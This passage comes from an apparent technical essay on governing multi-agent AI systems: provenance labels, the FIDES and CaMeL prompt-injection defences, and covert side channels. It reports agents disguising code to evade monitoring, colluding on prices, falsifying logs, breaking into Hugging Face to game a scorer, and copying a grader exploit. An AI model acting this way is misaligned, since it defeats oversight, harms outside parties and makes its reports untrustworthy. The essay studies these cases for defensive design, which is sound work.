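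A reviewer has different instructions from those agents and starts from finished code, so its errors should overlap less with the author's than the branch names suggest. The company needs to know how often a reviewer misses faults that its own model makes, but none of these experiments measured that.

A separate reviewer may be useful even when it runs on the same model as the agent it reviews. In an account of building applications with long-running agents, Anthropic reports that a separate evaluator is still too generous towards the work of language models, but that making it more sceptical was far easier than making an agent criticise its own work.

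The company can also make the two opinions more independent by running reviewers on another company's model and giving them the original request and test results without the author's explanation. Reviewers should record a verdict before discussing the change with its author, since *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* cites evidence that pressure to agree in debates can suppress a correct minority view. Tests help too, although a test written by the author's model may contain the same misconception as the code.

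To test whether any of this works, the company could count the faults that passed review but that customers or tests later found, for each pairing of author and reviewer models. Planting artificial faults would be quicker but might make the reviewers look better than they are, because planted faults may not be the kind that the author's model makes and the reviewer's model misses.

### Help from outside the role

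Strict roles can prevent an agent from giving easy, useful help. Suppose a billing author finds a spelling mistake in a platform file. It cannot correct the file, so it reports the mistake, and a platform author, reviewer and merger each handle the change. If each of the four agents uses 5,000 tokens to read the surrounding code, the correction takes 20,000 tokens instead of 5,000.

A better rule would let any author propose a change to any team's code but require approval from a reviewer on the team that owns it. The billing author could then write the correction itself, and author and reviewer would still be separate. Cursor found that workers would crowd onto the same error, which is a reason to add a limit, such as letting only one agent at a time claim a given fault.

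For emergencies, hospitals use "break-glass" access, which lets staff open records outside their normal permissions but alerts someone to check afterwards. The software company could similarly give an agent a temporary extra role, with a human's approval and an expiry time. It should not let the agent decide alone what counts as an emergency, because agents in Kanchi's tests sometimes exaggerated the severity of their incidents to get served first.

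### Changing and collecting roles

If an agent switches from author to reviewer halfway through a task, the governance layer can change its permissions immediately, but the agent's context still contains everything it read as an author. It may also still contain the agent's earlier reasons for thinking the code is correct. It is safer to start a new agent for the new role and give it only the data that the role needs.

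A newly created reviewer may not be independent of the author. An author agent could start a subagent, have it assigned the reviewer role and write its instructions. A check that only requires the author and reviewer to have different identities would accept this subagent. The layer should therefore use its record of each agent's parent to reject any reviewer created by the author or one of the author's descendants.

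Agents can also accumulate roles. Cursor's continuous executor ended up planning, exploring, researching, starting tasks, supervising workers, reviewing code, editing, merging and deciding when the work was finished. It began to pause at random, do workers' tasks itself and declare the project complete too early. Lin concludes it had too many roles at once.

Accumulated permissions are dangerous even when the agent can handle the work. Suppose that one week a reviewer fills in for an agent that merges changes, the next week it fills in for the agent that deploys them, and nobody withdraws the extra roles. Each assignment was reasonable at the time, but an attacker who takes over this agent could approve, merge and deploy a change. Making every temporary role expire prevents this. Each time the company assigns a role, it can also check whether that role forms a forbidden pair with any role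 the agent already holds, including roles it isn't using.

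## Provenance: tracking where messages and instructions come from

An agent can stay within its authority, budget and role and still do harm by relying on the wrong source. Provenance rules guard against this, but applying them requires the governance layer to track where messages and instructions came from, even as agents constantly mix and rewrite what they read.

### Sender, sources and authority

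The origin of a message can mean its sender, the information the sender based it on, or the authority behind any request it contains. When the billing worker asked the platform lead to roll back the date library, the sender was a colleague, the source was a stranger's forum post, and nobody with authority over the platform team had ordered the rollback. The authority graph shows whether a sender may give an order, but identifying the sender and its sources requires a separate record that must stay attached to the message.

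The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published a general model for such records, called PROV, in 2013. It covers entities, such as web pages, files and messages; activities, such as writing a summary, which use entities and produce new ones; and agents, which are the people, organisations or programs responsible for the activities. A PROV record could show that a summary derives from a web page, that a worker wrote it, and that the worker was acting for its team lead. Anyone who follows these links backwards from a message finds everything that went into it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls for a similar chain for actions, from the source data to the final effect, with one entry for each handover between agents.

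A digital signature makes part of the record hard to forge. The sender's software computes the signature from the message and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed exactly this text. A valid signature from the billing lead rules out forgery and later changes, unless someone has stolen the key. But the signature is just as valid if the lead copied or misread a stranger's claim, or invented one. If an attacker has planted instructions in the lead's context, the lead will sign the attacker's message with its own key.

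### Integrity labels

The full history of a message quickly becomes too long to read. If every message draws on 20 others, each has 8,000 sources three steps back. An integrity label condenses this history into a single value that software can compare with a threshold.

The idea comes from a model that Kenneth Biba published in 1977. In its strictest version, a program may not read data less trusted than itself or change data more trusted than itself. A looser version lets programs read anything, but a program's own level drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read. The looser version suits agents better, since many of them have to read web pages and emails. It works in four steps:

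1. When content enters the system, the governance layer labels it according to its source, for example "external" (0), "internal" (1) or "human instruction" (2).
2. When an agent reads something, its context takes the lowest label of anything in it.
3. Everything the agent then writes or proposes gets the context's label.
4. Each kind of action has a minimum label, and the enforcement point compares the proposal's label with it.

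For an output that draws on inputs x_1 to x_n, the rule is

label(output) = min(label(x_1), …, label(x_n)).

Suppose a billing worker reads a web page claiming that a new version of the date library repairs the invoicing fault. The claim then makes its way up the 100-agent software company:

| Agent | What it reads | What it writes | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing worker | The web page (external) and its team's code (internal) | A summary for its lead | External |
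| Billing lead | The summary (external) and its own notes (internal) | A request that the coordinator deploy the new version | External |
| Coordinator | The request (external) and the release plan (human instruction) | An order to the platform lead to deploy | External |

The coordinator is allowed to instruct the platform lead, and the platform lead's role includes deployment. But the order is still labelled "external" and deployment requires at least "internal", so the enforcement point blocks it and sends it to a human. The record also shows the human that all three agents relied on one web page. Without it, the human might think the agents had reached the same conclusion independently.

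Labels can also name sources. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), an agent that fetches a page from phony.com gets a label containing that address. The software company could then let the library's official site justify a test but give an unknown site no influence.

### FIDES hides untrusted text

Under these rules, an agent that has read one web page can no longer deploy anything, even if the deployment has nothing to do with the page. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called FIDES that reduces this problem. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text and shows the agent only a name for it. If a user asks the agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague, the agent calls a second model, which has no tools, to write the summary, then sends the result without seeing it. An instruction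 hidden in an email could spoil the summary, but it could not make the agent send anything else.

Sometimes the next step depends on what the text says, as when a user wants a calendar entry only if an email proposes a meeting. The agent can read the email, which lowers the agent's label, or ask the second model for a yes or no. An attacker could still cause a wrong answer, but a yes or no can't carry new instructions, so a policy may let it guide an action. Costa and colleagues did not test this option.

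They tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions. By their own count, which leaves out cases they thought the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. Label checks stopped all of them, whether or not the system also hid the text. Hiding the text mainly helped the agent complete ordinary tasks when there was no attack:

| Type of task | No protection | Label checks alone | FIDES with label checks |
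|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four types, completion fell from 84% to 42% with label checks alone and to 50% with FIDES. Part of the loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes with stored text. With o1, a model better at reasoning, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. But a better model can't recover every lost task, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks are meant to prevent.

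Stopping every attack depended on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. But a company has to decide which sources to distrust before it knows where attacks will come from.

### CaMeL and the gap between agents

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is stricter about planning. One model receives only the user's request and writes a complete program before any data arrive. A second model, which has no tools, processes the data. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks policies before every tool call. Data can determine which branch of the program runs but cannot add a new step. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks and completed about as many tasks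 as an unprotected agent.

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and its protection can fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, applied it to each of three agents: an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. A user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague, Julie. The database contained a planted instruction to email the details to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator both treated the text as data and kept to their plans. But the orchestrator put the summary into its instruction to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole instruction, including the summary, as a trusted request. The notification agent sent the details to both Julie and the attacker.

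Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each handover into two channels. One carries instructions, which may not depend on anything a tool returned. The other carries data and a record of where the data came from, and the receiving agent's planning model never sees the contents.

They tested five models on a version of AgentDojo adapted for groups, with 949 attack cases per model. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without protection, in 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and in none with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is about nine attacks, all of which got through at a handover. The attack goals came from a benchmark for single agents, so an attacker who targeted handovers would probably succeed more often against separately protected agents.

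Agents completed less ordinary work than the earlier report suggests. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent CaMeL reduced completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the agent could tell it needed an extra step only after seeing some data, when its plan was already fixed.

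Multi-CaMeL also assumes a tree in which agents communicate only with their superior and subordinates. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave direct contact between peers and shared memory to later work. The software company would therefore need another way to handle warnings that workers send to other teams' leads. An unexpected warning would also be of little use to a lead that had to plan without reading it.

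### When nearly everything is external

A rule that gives each output the lowest trust label among its inputs can mark most of a company's work as untrusted. Suppose 5% of messages carry external content and each output draws on 20 messages. If the messages are independent, about 64% of outputs (1 − 0.95^20) will be labeled "external". If agents then draw on 20 of these outputs at a time, almost everything they produce will be labeled external too. To keep the share of external outputs at 10% in the first round, only about 0.5% of messages could carry external content. The real share may be lower than 64% if external content is concentrated in a few conversations.

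Researchers call this label creep. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that it can make agents unusable unless there are safe, automatic rules for relaxing labels. And if a human has to approve nearly every consequential action, the label no longer helps them pick out the suspicious ones.

Restricting who may communicate can make label creep worse. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of five working agents on tasks with 20 tool calls. The labels marked sensitive rather than untrusted data, but spread the same way. When four of the calls introduced a label, the share of labelled calls was about five percentage points higher in a star than in an ideal graph, four points higher in a hierarchy and three points higher in a ring. A fully connected group matched the ideal because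 no agent had to relay messages meant for others.

This drawback is small compared with the savings from having fewer channels. It also depends on the assumption that an agent picks up the label of everything it relays. A coordinator could avoid picking up labels by forwarding stored text without reading it. Gregory and colleagues also found that giving only a few agents the tools that introduce labels reduced the spread of labels. In the software company, for example, one worker in each team could do all the web research.

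More precise tracking would help as well. The governance layer records what was in an agent's context but not which parts influenced the output. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs did. For one agent running on a small model, it removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed a real influence in 3.9% of episodes. If each of the software company's outputs used only five of its 20 messages, about 23% would need the label "external". Removing half of the unnecessary labels at random would reduce the share with that label from 64% to 47%. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests another approach, in which labels record how much information an output carries about each source.

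Tracking can also miss influence. A web page may change which action an agent chooses even if none of the page's words appear in the action. In tests from *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), FIDES missed 23 of 40 such cases. It also raised false alarms in 94 of 140 cases where nothing had passed from the source to the action. The paper's own system, NeuroTaint, missed three of the 40 and raised one false alarm in the 140. But on 14 harmless cases with several sources or overlapping topics, NeuroTaint flagged all 14, while FIDES flagged nine. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance for agents, concludes that influence can make an action unsafe even when its content looks harmless.

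### Who may raise a label?

Raising a label gives content more power over what agents do, so an agent should not be able to raise the label of content it wants to act on. A human can do it instead. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, an extension of FIDES in which the agent can ask a person to endorse a piece of data. If an email lists ten jobs, the person can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer human decisions than FIDES on AgentDojo. Without human help, it completed up to 9% more tasks.

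The saving carries a risk, because endorsing the email approves everything in it. A reviewer who overlooks a hidden eleventh instruction has approved it too, whereas with separate approvals the reviewer would have been asked about that action on its own.

Kolluri and colleagues also argue that label checks hinder agents less than studies suggest. Studies usually compare an agent with label checks to an unprotected agent that acts freely, but real products often ask for permission before consequential actions. An agent with label checks has to ask only when it can't show that an action complies with the policy.

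Software can safely raise the trust labels on some data. If the company needs only a version number from a web page, a program can check that the text has the right format, which leaves almost no room for instructions, though the number could still be wrong. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might also raise a document's label if a detector finds no planted instructions in it, but they warn against relying too heavily on such detectors.

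The company can often get better evidence instead of raising a label, as with the invoice tests. The test system's report is labeled internal because it comes from running the company's own product. The governance layer should send the report directly to the coordinator, because anything written by a worker that had read the forum post would carry the post's label.

### Summaries and shared memory

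Agents often lose track of where claims came from when they rewrite each other's text. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes tests in which agents passed claims through five stages. The meaning of the claims changed, and unsupported details accumulated. A framework that kept each claim separate from its source, evidence and history preserved the meaning better and reduced the unsupported details. It did not stop false claims or check whether claims were true.

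The company therefore can't rely on phrases such as "according to a forum post", which an agent may drop to save space. The governance layer has to store the label and the sources outside the text, where no agent can edit them.

Shared memory makes the loss more serious because a note can outlast the conversation it came from. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists "provenance collapse" as one of four ways such memory can fail. If an agent merges three notes into one without sources, other agents may treat a stranger's claim as company knowledge weeks later. The merged note should keep all the sources and take the lowest of the three labels. In the AI Village, agents took an empty file as proof that a contact list existed. A similar record would have shown that one of them had just created the file and put nothing in it.

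### Who keeps the record?

Agents should not write their own provenance records. When Anthropic gave agents incompatible orders on a shared machine, some disguised their code as another agent's. One agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as a TypeScript program so that a rival's monitoring software would not interfere with it. Jin and colleagues have the host program record events, rather than the agents, so that the program's owner can trace a failure to the decision that caused it.

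An agent's own account can still be useful. The governance layer can reliably record that 20 messages were in an agent's context, while the agent may be able to name the two it used. The company could keep the agent's account as a comment for reviewers but calculate the label from the layer's record.

Such records take up little space if they point to sources instead of copying them. If 100 agents each send 20 messages per hour around the clock, they send 48,000 per day. At one kilobyte per record, that is 48 megabytes per day, or less than 18 gigabytes per year. Saving the whole context behind each message would take about 19 gigabytes per day if the average context were 400 kilobytes. The layer still needs its own copy of each web page the agents use, because the original may change.

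Provenance records can reveal secrets even if they contain no message text. A list of the files an agent read could show that the company is investigating a particular customer. Under FIDES's rule for confidential data, only people who may read all the sources may read what an agent derives from them. If the billing and finance teams can read one source, and the billing and platform teams can read another, only the billing team can read the result. The same rule could apply to provenance records, so that a receiving agent could see a message's label without seeing the list of sources.

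Personal data is harder to delete if the records contain copies of it. The company can replace each copy with a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the data. But if the data was something like a telephone number, anyone with the record could calculate the fingerprint of every possible number until one matched.

### Known sources can be wrong

Someone still has to check whether a statement is correct, even when its source is known. An agent in the AI Village invented a list of 93 contacts, and the list would have been labelled "internal" if the agent had used only trusted inputs. A stranger's post about the date library would be labelled "external" even if it were accurate.

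Anthropic tested whether Claude models notice when a known source is unreliable. In each run, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not observe. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, each covering part of that world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered for the decisions. Nobody told the agent that a scout might lie, but the reports overlapped, so false ones eventually contradicted honest ones.

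Anthropic compared the agents with two simple strategies: "trust everyone", which averages all the reports, and "learn who lies", which ignores a scout once contradictions with two others identify it as the liar. Newer models generally came closer to "learn who lies", the better strategy. In the route task, Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy as the scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models fell as low as 62%.

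Software could apply "learn who lies" without relying on the model's judgement. The governance layer could count how often each agent's reports conflict with those of two others and lower the labels of agents that are often contradicted. This requires a reliable record of who reported what and at least three agents reporting on the same thing. If two of them run on the same model and make the same mistake, the layer would lower the label of the agent that was right.

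## Communication outside the permitted channels

The rules on authority, budgets, roles and provenance work only if the governance layer recognises an interaction when it happens. A side channel is a means of communication that the layer does not recognise as communication. For example, if two agents may not message each other but can both edit the same file, one can leave a note there for the other. No message passes through the enforcement point, so the layer does not apply its rules about messages.

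### Anything one agent can change and another can read

In 1973, Butler Lampson asked how to keep an ordinary program from leaking the data it works on. He pointed out that even if its messages were blocked, the program could still signal to a cooperating program by locking and unlocking a file, or by making the computer run faster and slower.

A shared file can let agents bypass restrictions on who may message whom. If the 100-agent software company is organised as a strict tree but keeps a test log that every agent can read and write, any agent can reach any other, as though all 9,900 directed channels were open. Complete mediation would require checking each log entry as a message to the other 99 agents.

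Some side channels carry far more information than others. An agent could fit a 200-token message, about 800 characters, into one code comment. If the agent could signal only by submitting or not submitting a test job each minute, it would send one bit per minute. At six bits per character, the same message would take 80 hours.

In 1983 Richard Kemmerer proposed a methodical way to find such channels, which is to list everything that programs share and note who can change it and who can detect the change. For the software company, part of the list might look like this:

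| Shared item | Who can change it | Who can detect the change | What it could carry | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments in the code | Authors | Reviewers in all teams | Whole messages | Review comments as well as code |
| Test log | Any agent that runs tests | All agents | Whole messages, if it accepts free text | Accept only the test's name and result |
| Shared notes | All agents | All agents | Whole messages | Send every note through the governance layer |
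| Test server's queue | Any agent that submits jobs | Any agent waiting for a slot | About one bit per minute | Give each team fixed slots |

The last remedy would leave slots empty whenever a team had nothing to test, and the channel is too slow to justify that waste. The company would do better to start with the items that accept free text.

An agent can also influence another without trying to communicate, as with the empty file in the AI Village. A slow channel can be enough if the agents only need to exchange one number, such as a price.

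### Prices as messages

Anthropic tested this with a Bertrand game, a standard economic model in which sellers of the same product each set a price and customers buy from the cheapest. Three to eight agents played. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each was supposed to maximise its own profit. In theory, competition pushes the selling price down to about the wholesale price.

When the agents had a private channel, they colluded. One proposed cooperation in the first round, arguing that a price war would hurt everyone's margin, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny, using the public board that listed them.

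A public list of prices gives sellers everything they need to sustain a high price. Suppose m sellers charge the same price and together earn a profit of Π per round, so each earns Π/m. A seller that undercuts the others slightly gets nearly all of Π once. If the others respond by cutting their prices to cost for good, it earns nothing afterwards. If the game continues after each round with probability δ, keeping the high price is at least as profitable when

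(Π/m)/(1 − δ) ≥ Π, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/m.

With three sellers, δ must be at least 0.67, and with eight it must be at least 0.875. For example, three sellers that buy at 10, sell at 15 and share 90 customers earn 150 each per round. A seller that undercut the others would earn just under 450 once, but a patient seller would earn that much in three rounds without undercutting.

Anthropic's result shows that this can happen, but not how often. Anthropic does not report how many games it ran without direct channels or how high the matched prices were. Competition could also make prices match to the penny, if every seller charged the wholesale price. Agents running on the same model might also choose the same price independently. A comparison with agents that could not see the listings would help separate these explanations.

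A market operator cannot remove the listings, because customers need them. It could show them only to customers, but a seller could pose as one. Detecting the results of collusion may be easier than finding the channel, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues took this approach with their simulated firms. Their measures included how far firms specialised in particular products and how concentrated sales became. Such measures work even if nobody knows how the firms coordinate, but they need a reliable estimate of what honest competition would look like.

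### Agents that were supposed to work alone

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over roughly five days, through infrastructure they shared for another purpose. About 700 joined the attack.

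Most of the activity came from agents that were stuck. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They had already found answers that would have passed, but they kept going because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, which OpenAI's version did not do.

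The agents soon developed a hierarchy that no human had approved. One agent sent an estimated 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR selected at random, nine had received work that could be traced to that agent. In a case OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated because the attack seemed unauthorised. A second agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated it as permission. Neither had authority to approve the attack, but a side channel has no enforcement point that would downgrade such an order to a request.

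Of 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. METR found that agents sometimes expressed ethical doubts but rarely acted on them, though OpenAI reports that some agents refused to take part and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started never took part in the exchange. Anderson points out that agents probably found the others only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that did may have been unusually easy to persuade. The 90% figure therefore does not show that nine in ten agents would join any such group.

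METR's evidence also has limits. The investigators had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 very long records of agents' work, so they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis. Those agents made mistakes and ran on a model that had taken part in the attack. In about 7% of the records, agents had falsified some of their own actions, although METR saw only small tests of this. A governance layer's log is therefore reliable only if agents cannot reach the software that writes it.

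OpenAI attributes the unauthorised communication partly to training. It trains some agents to delegate work and communicate, and believes that they carried this over to settings where they were supposed to work alone. Often an agent left a note as a memory aid, and other agents that found it realised that they could reply. Unauthorised communication became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model involved. This fits OpenAI's explanation, but its account doesn't compare the model with one that had never learned to work in groups.

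Agents have also communicated through public websites. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes 18,000 posts on a German wiki in June by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Their task allowed them to read the internet but not to write on it, and they used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. Anderson reports that the UK's AI Security Institute saw agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 use public code repositories to coordinate across separate tests.

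In early July, OpenAI rebuilt its agents' shared system after an outage, which happened to erase an earlier set of messages between agents. New agents were communicating again within a day of the tests restarting. One internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages in late May, but the people who handled the outage did not realise how much agents were communicating. A company therefore needs a way to detect side channels and a rule for who must be told about them.

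In August, OpenAI announced several changes:

- It is separating risky work more strictly, so that one breach should not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.
- It now requires automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or tests.
- Alerts go directly to researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
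- It is training models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stop when a task is impossible.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The monitor will probably do worse on future incidents, because OpenAI improved it using what it had learned from this one. Thirty minutes is also long enough for the 1,200 agents to have exchanged about 290 more messages and files at their average rate. In the longer term, OpenAI wants software to shut down severe cases without waiting for a human.

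### A false proof spreads through a permitted channel

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Paglieri et al., 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro were allowed to communicate freely while trying to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. Clark and The Next Web (*100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*) report the details.

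The agents had a public message board, private messages and a shared library. They wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check each step. When the automatic grader accepted a proof, the system added it to the library, where every agent could study it. The instructions forbade cheating and stated that any attempt would earn no credit.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 of the conjectures honestly. Then one agent found a flaw that made the grader accept false proofs. These proofs went into the library, where other agents studied them and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the grader had accepted false proofs of the remaining 34 conjectures.

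| Group | Share of agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the ban and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5% | Refused at first, then cheated |
| Objectors | 24% | Refused to cheat and protested |
| Unaware | 62% | Never noticed the cheating |

14 agents cheated and 24 objected. The agents that changed their minds and cheated did so partly because nobody had punished the earlier cheats, which made the warning look like a bluff. The scoring also favoured cheating. Each conjecture was credited to the first agent with an accepted proof, so an agent working on an honest proof could lose the credit at any moment to an agent with a false proof.

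The objectors were active. They checked the library, warned others in public and in private, filed complaints and proposed repairs to the grader. Some stopped working in protest. None of this stopped the cheating, for several reasons:

- Complaints went to an address that nobody monitored during the run. The researchers read them afterwards.
- Agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that submitted it.
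- The cheating was over quickly. At least one public warning said that all the problems were already gone.
- A boycott left the remaining conjectures to the cheats.

The library made things worse because it treated the grader's approval as a guarantee of quality. In provenance terms, every false proof received a high integrity label. The system could have held new proofs back until a second, independent program had checked them. Paglieri and colleagues argue that repairs to graders can't keep up with agents that keep finding new flaws. That is a good reason not to rely on repairs alone, but a second check might still have prevented this collapse.

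The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it is unlikely to be a chance result. The percentages in the table may not hold for other models, tasks or scoring rules.

### Isolation or monitored channels?

OpenAI's case suggests better isolation of agents as one response. Through the group, agents gained abilities that METR thinks even very long-running agents could not have achieved alone. If an agent can do its job without others, contact with them only adds risk. In the contagion model, complete isolation reduces the number of contacts to zero, so a bad practice cannot spread however persuasive it is.

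In a passage quoted by The Indian Express, Paglieri and colleagues write that denying agents legitimate channels "only encourages them to establish unmonitored back-channels". They want companies to provide channels that agents will prefer and that humans can monitor. The channels that spread the false proofs also let the objectors discover them and warn others.

Another proposal, taken from Elinor Ostrom, is to give agents rules for dealing with offenders. Ostrom studied communities that share resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. She found that those that lasted usually gave members a say in the rules and often used graduated sanctions, which start small and increase with repeated offences.

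The software company could apply this to a shared library of code fixes. One objection would mark a fix as disputed, and a second, from another team, would hide it until it had been independently tested. If the fix failed the test, its author would lose the right to publish for a day. After repeated failures, the governance layer would suspend the author and inform a human. Objections that proved wrong would use up some of the objector's message budget, so that cheats could not keep honest work hidden by repeatedly objecting to it.

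Letting agents vote would be less reliable. Of the 38 DeepMind agents that knew about the cheating, 24 (63%) objected. But the objectors were only 24% of the whole group, so a rule requiring a majority of all agents would have failed unless they had first convinced many of the others.

Monitored channels are also hard to oversee. Reading 70,000 messages and files at ten seconds each would take one person about 194 hours, or almost five working weeks. Software would have to do most of the reading, and METR's experience shows how unreliable AI analysis of such material can be. Anderson also warns that if behaviour that a monitor penalises still earns high rewards in training, models may learn to hide it better, perhaps in coded messages that look innocent.

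An official channel also does not guarantee that agents will use it for official purposes, as the private channel in Anthropic's pricing game showed.

Neither case settles the dispute. OpenAI's agents were isolated only in theory, because they shared infrastructure they could change. Their behaviour is a strong reason not to assume that a ban has worked, but only weak evidence against real isolation. DeepMind's agents had open channels, but nobody monitored their complaints or acted on them during the run, so the case did not test the system Paglieri and colleagues recommend.

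The claim that bans cause hidden channels goes beyond the evidence. A case study without a comparison group cannot show what the same agents would have done under different rules. DeepMind did not run a version without channels, and the OpenAI agents differed from DeepMind's in model, training, tasks and safeguards. OpenAI's agents might have built their own message board even if they had been given an official one, especially if its rules forbade discussion of cheating.

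The Next Web also says that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating in DeepMind's group. This is plausible for the first agent, which found the flaw by itself. Without the library, fewer agents would probably have copied the method. But a single cheating agent might still have claimed all 34 conjectures, because each went to whoever submitted first, and no other agent could have seen that the proofs were false.

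A company can use both approaches for different work. The software company's reviewers should not see one another's verdicts before recording their own, so isolation suits them. But its billing and platform teams have to warn each other about faults, and if they have no official way to do it, even well-behaved agents have a reason to leave notes in the code.

### What a controlled test would compare

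A proper test would assign groups of agents at random to different rules and keep everything else the same. All groups would use the same model, budget and tasks, some of them impossible. The grader would have the same planted flaw, and the whole test would run in a simulated environment with no connection to real systems. The main comparisons would be:

| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| A ban on messages or an open channel, with the same shared files in both | Does a ban make agents more likely to use side channels? |
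| A ban with shared files or a ban without them | How much does real isolation reduce contact, and how much useful work does it cost? |
| An open channel with or without a monitor that can pause agents | Does monitoring stop bad practices or push them elsewhere? |
| A monitored channel with or without the power to dispute and sanction | Do objections change the outcome when agents can enforce them? |

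Researchers would record how often agents used a side channel, how many cheated, how quickly anyone caught them and how many tasks the group completed honestly. Counting only secret messages would miss cases like the pricing game. To measure influence directly, researchers could replay a situation with one agent's trace, such as a price listing, removed or changed. If a seller is much more likely to charge 15 after a rival lists 15 than after the rival lists 12, the listing has influenced the seller, whether or not either agent meant to communicate.

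The test would need many groups, because agents in the same group influence one another and do not count as independent observations. If side channels appeared in 20% of groups with an open channel and 50% of groups under a ban, the test would need about 40 groups under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With ten agents per group, the first comparison would require 800 agents.

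The market experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues is a useful template because it tested different kinds of rules in the same simulated market, although it did not vary which channels the firms could use. A test of side channels should also include models with and without training in group work, because if OpenAI is right about where the habit came from, a ban could be harmless for one model and ineffective for another.

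## Collectives whose agents have different owners

The 100-agent software company can check every interaction between its agents because it owns them all and runs the systems they use. When one of them buys something from another company's agent, the governance layer can still check what its own agent sends, but it has no record of who instructed the other agent, what that agent has read or how much it is allowed to promise.

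### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort collectives into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. In the first tier, a single organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations follow shared rules, which they negotiate among themselves or accept from a platform such as an online marketplace. The third tier covers open environments, where agents deal with strangers on the internet and no rules bind both sides.

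The tiers affect all four kinds of rules:

| Rules | One organisation | Several under agreed rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The organisation decides who may instruct whom | Each organisation authorises its own agents, and the agreement defines which promises are binding | Each organisation authorises its own agents and treats outside requests as untrusted |
| Budgets | The organisation caps all spending | Each organisation caps its own agents, and the platform can ration shared resources | Each organisation caps its own agents, and nobody caps the total |
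| Roles | The organisation assigns every role | The agreement defines roles such as buyer and seller, and the platform can enforce them | Each organisation restricts its own agents, but a stranger may lie about its role |
| Provenance | One log covers the whole chain | Each organisation logs its own part, and shared identities connect the parts | Records connect only if both sides have adopted the same standards |

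A company's tier depends on where it deploys its agents, not on how capable they are. The company can change tier without noticing. Suppose the software company has tested its support agent only with human customers. If a customer sends an agent instead, the company is dealing with an agent it does not govern. It could offer agents a separate channel, but it couldn't force them to use it.

### What goes wrong between owners

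In the second tier, agents can misunderstand each other even when they fill in the same form. One company may use a "deadline" field for the day goods leave the warehouse and another for the day they arrive. Required fields would have prevented the mistaken flight booking to Sydney, but they don't prevent this error because each agent fills in the field correctly by its own company's definition.

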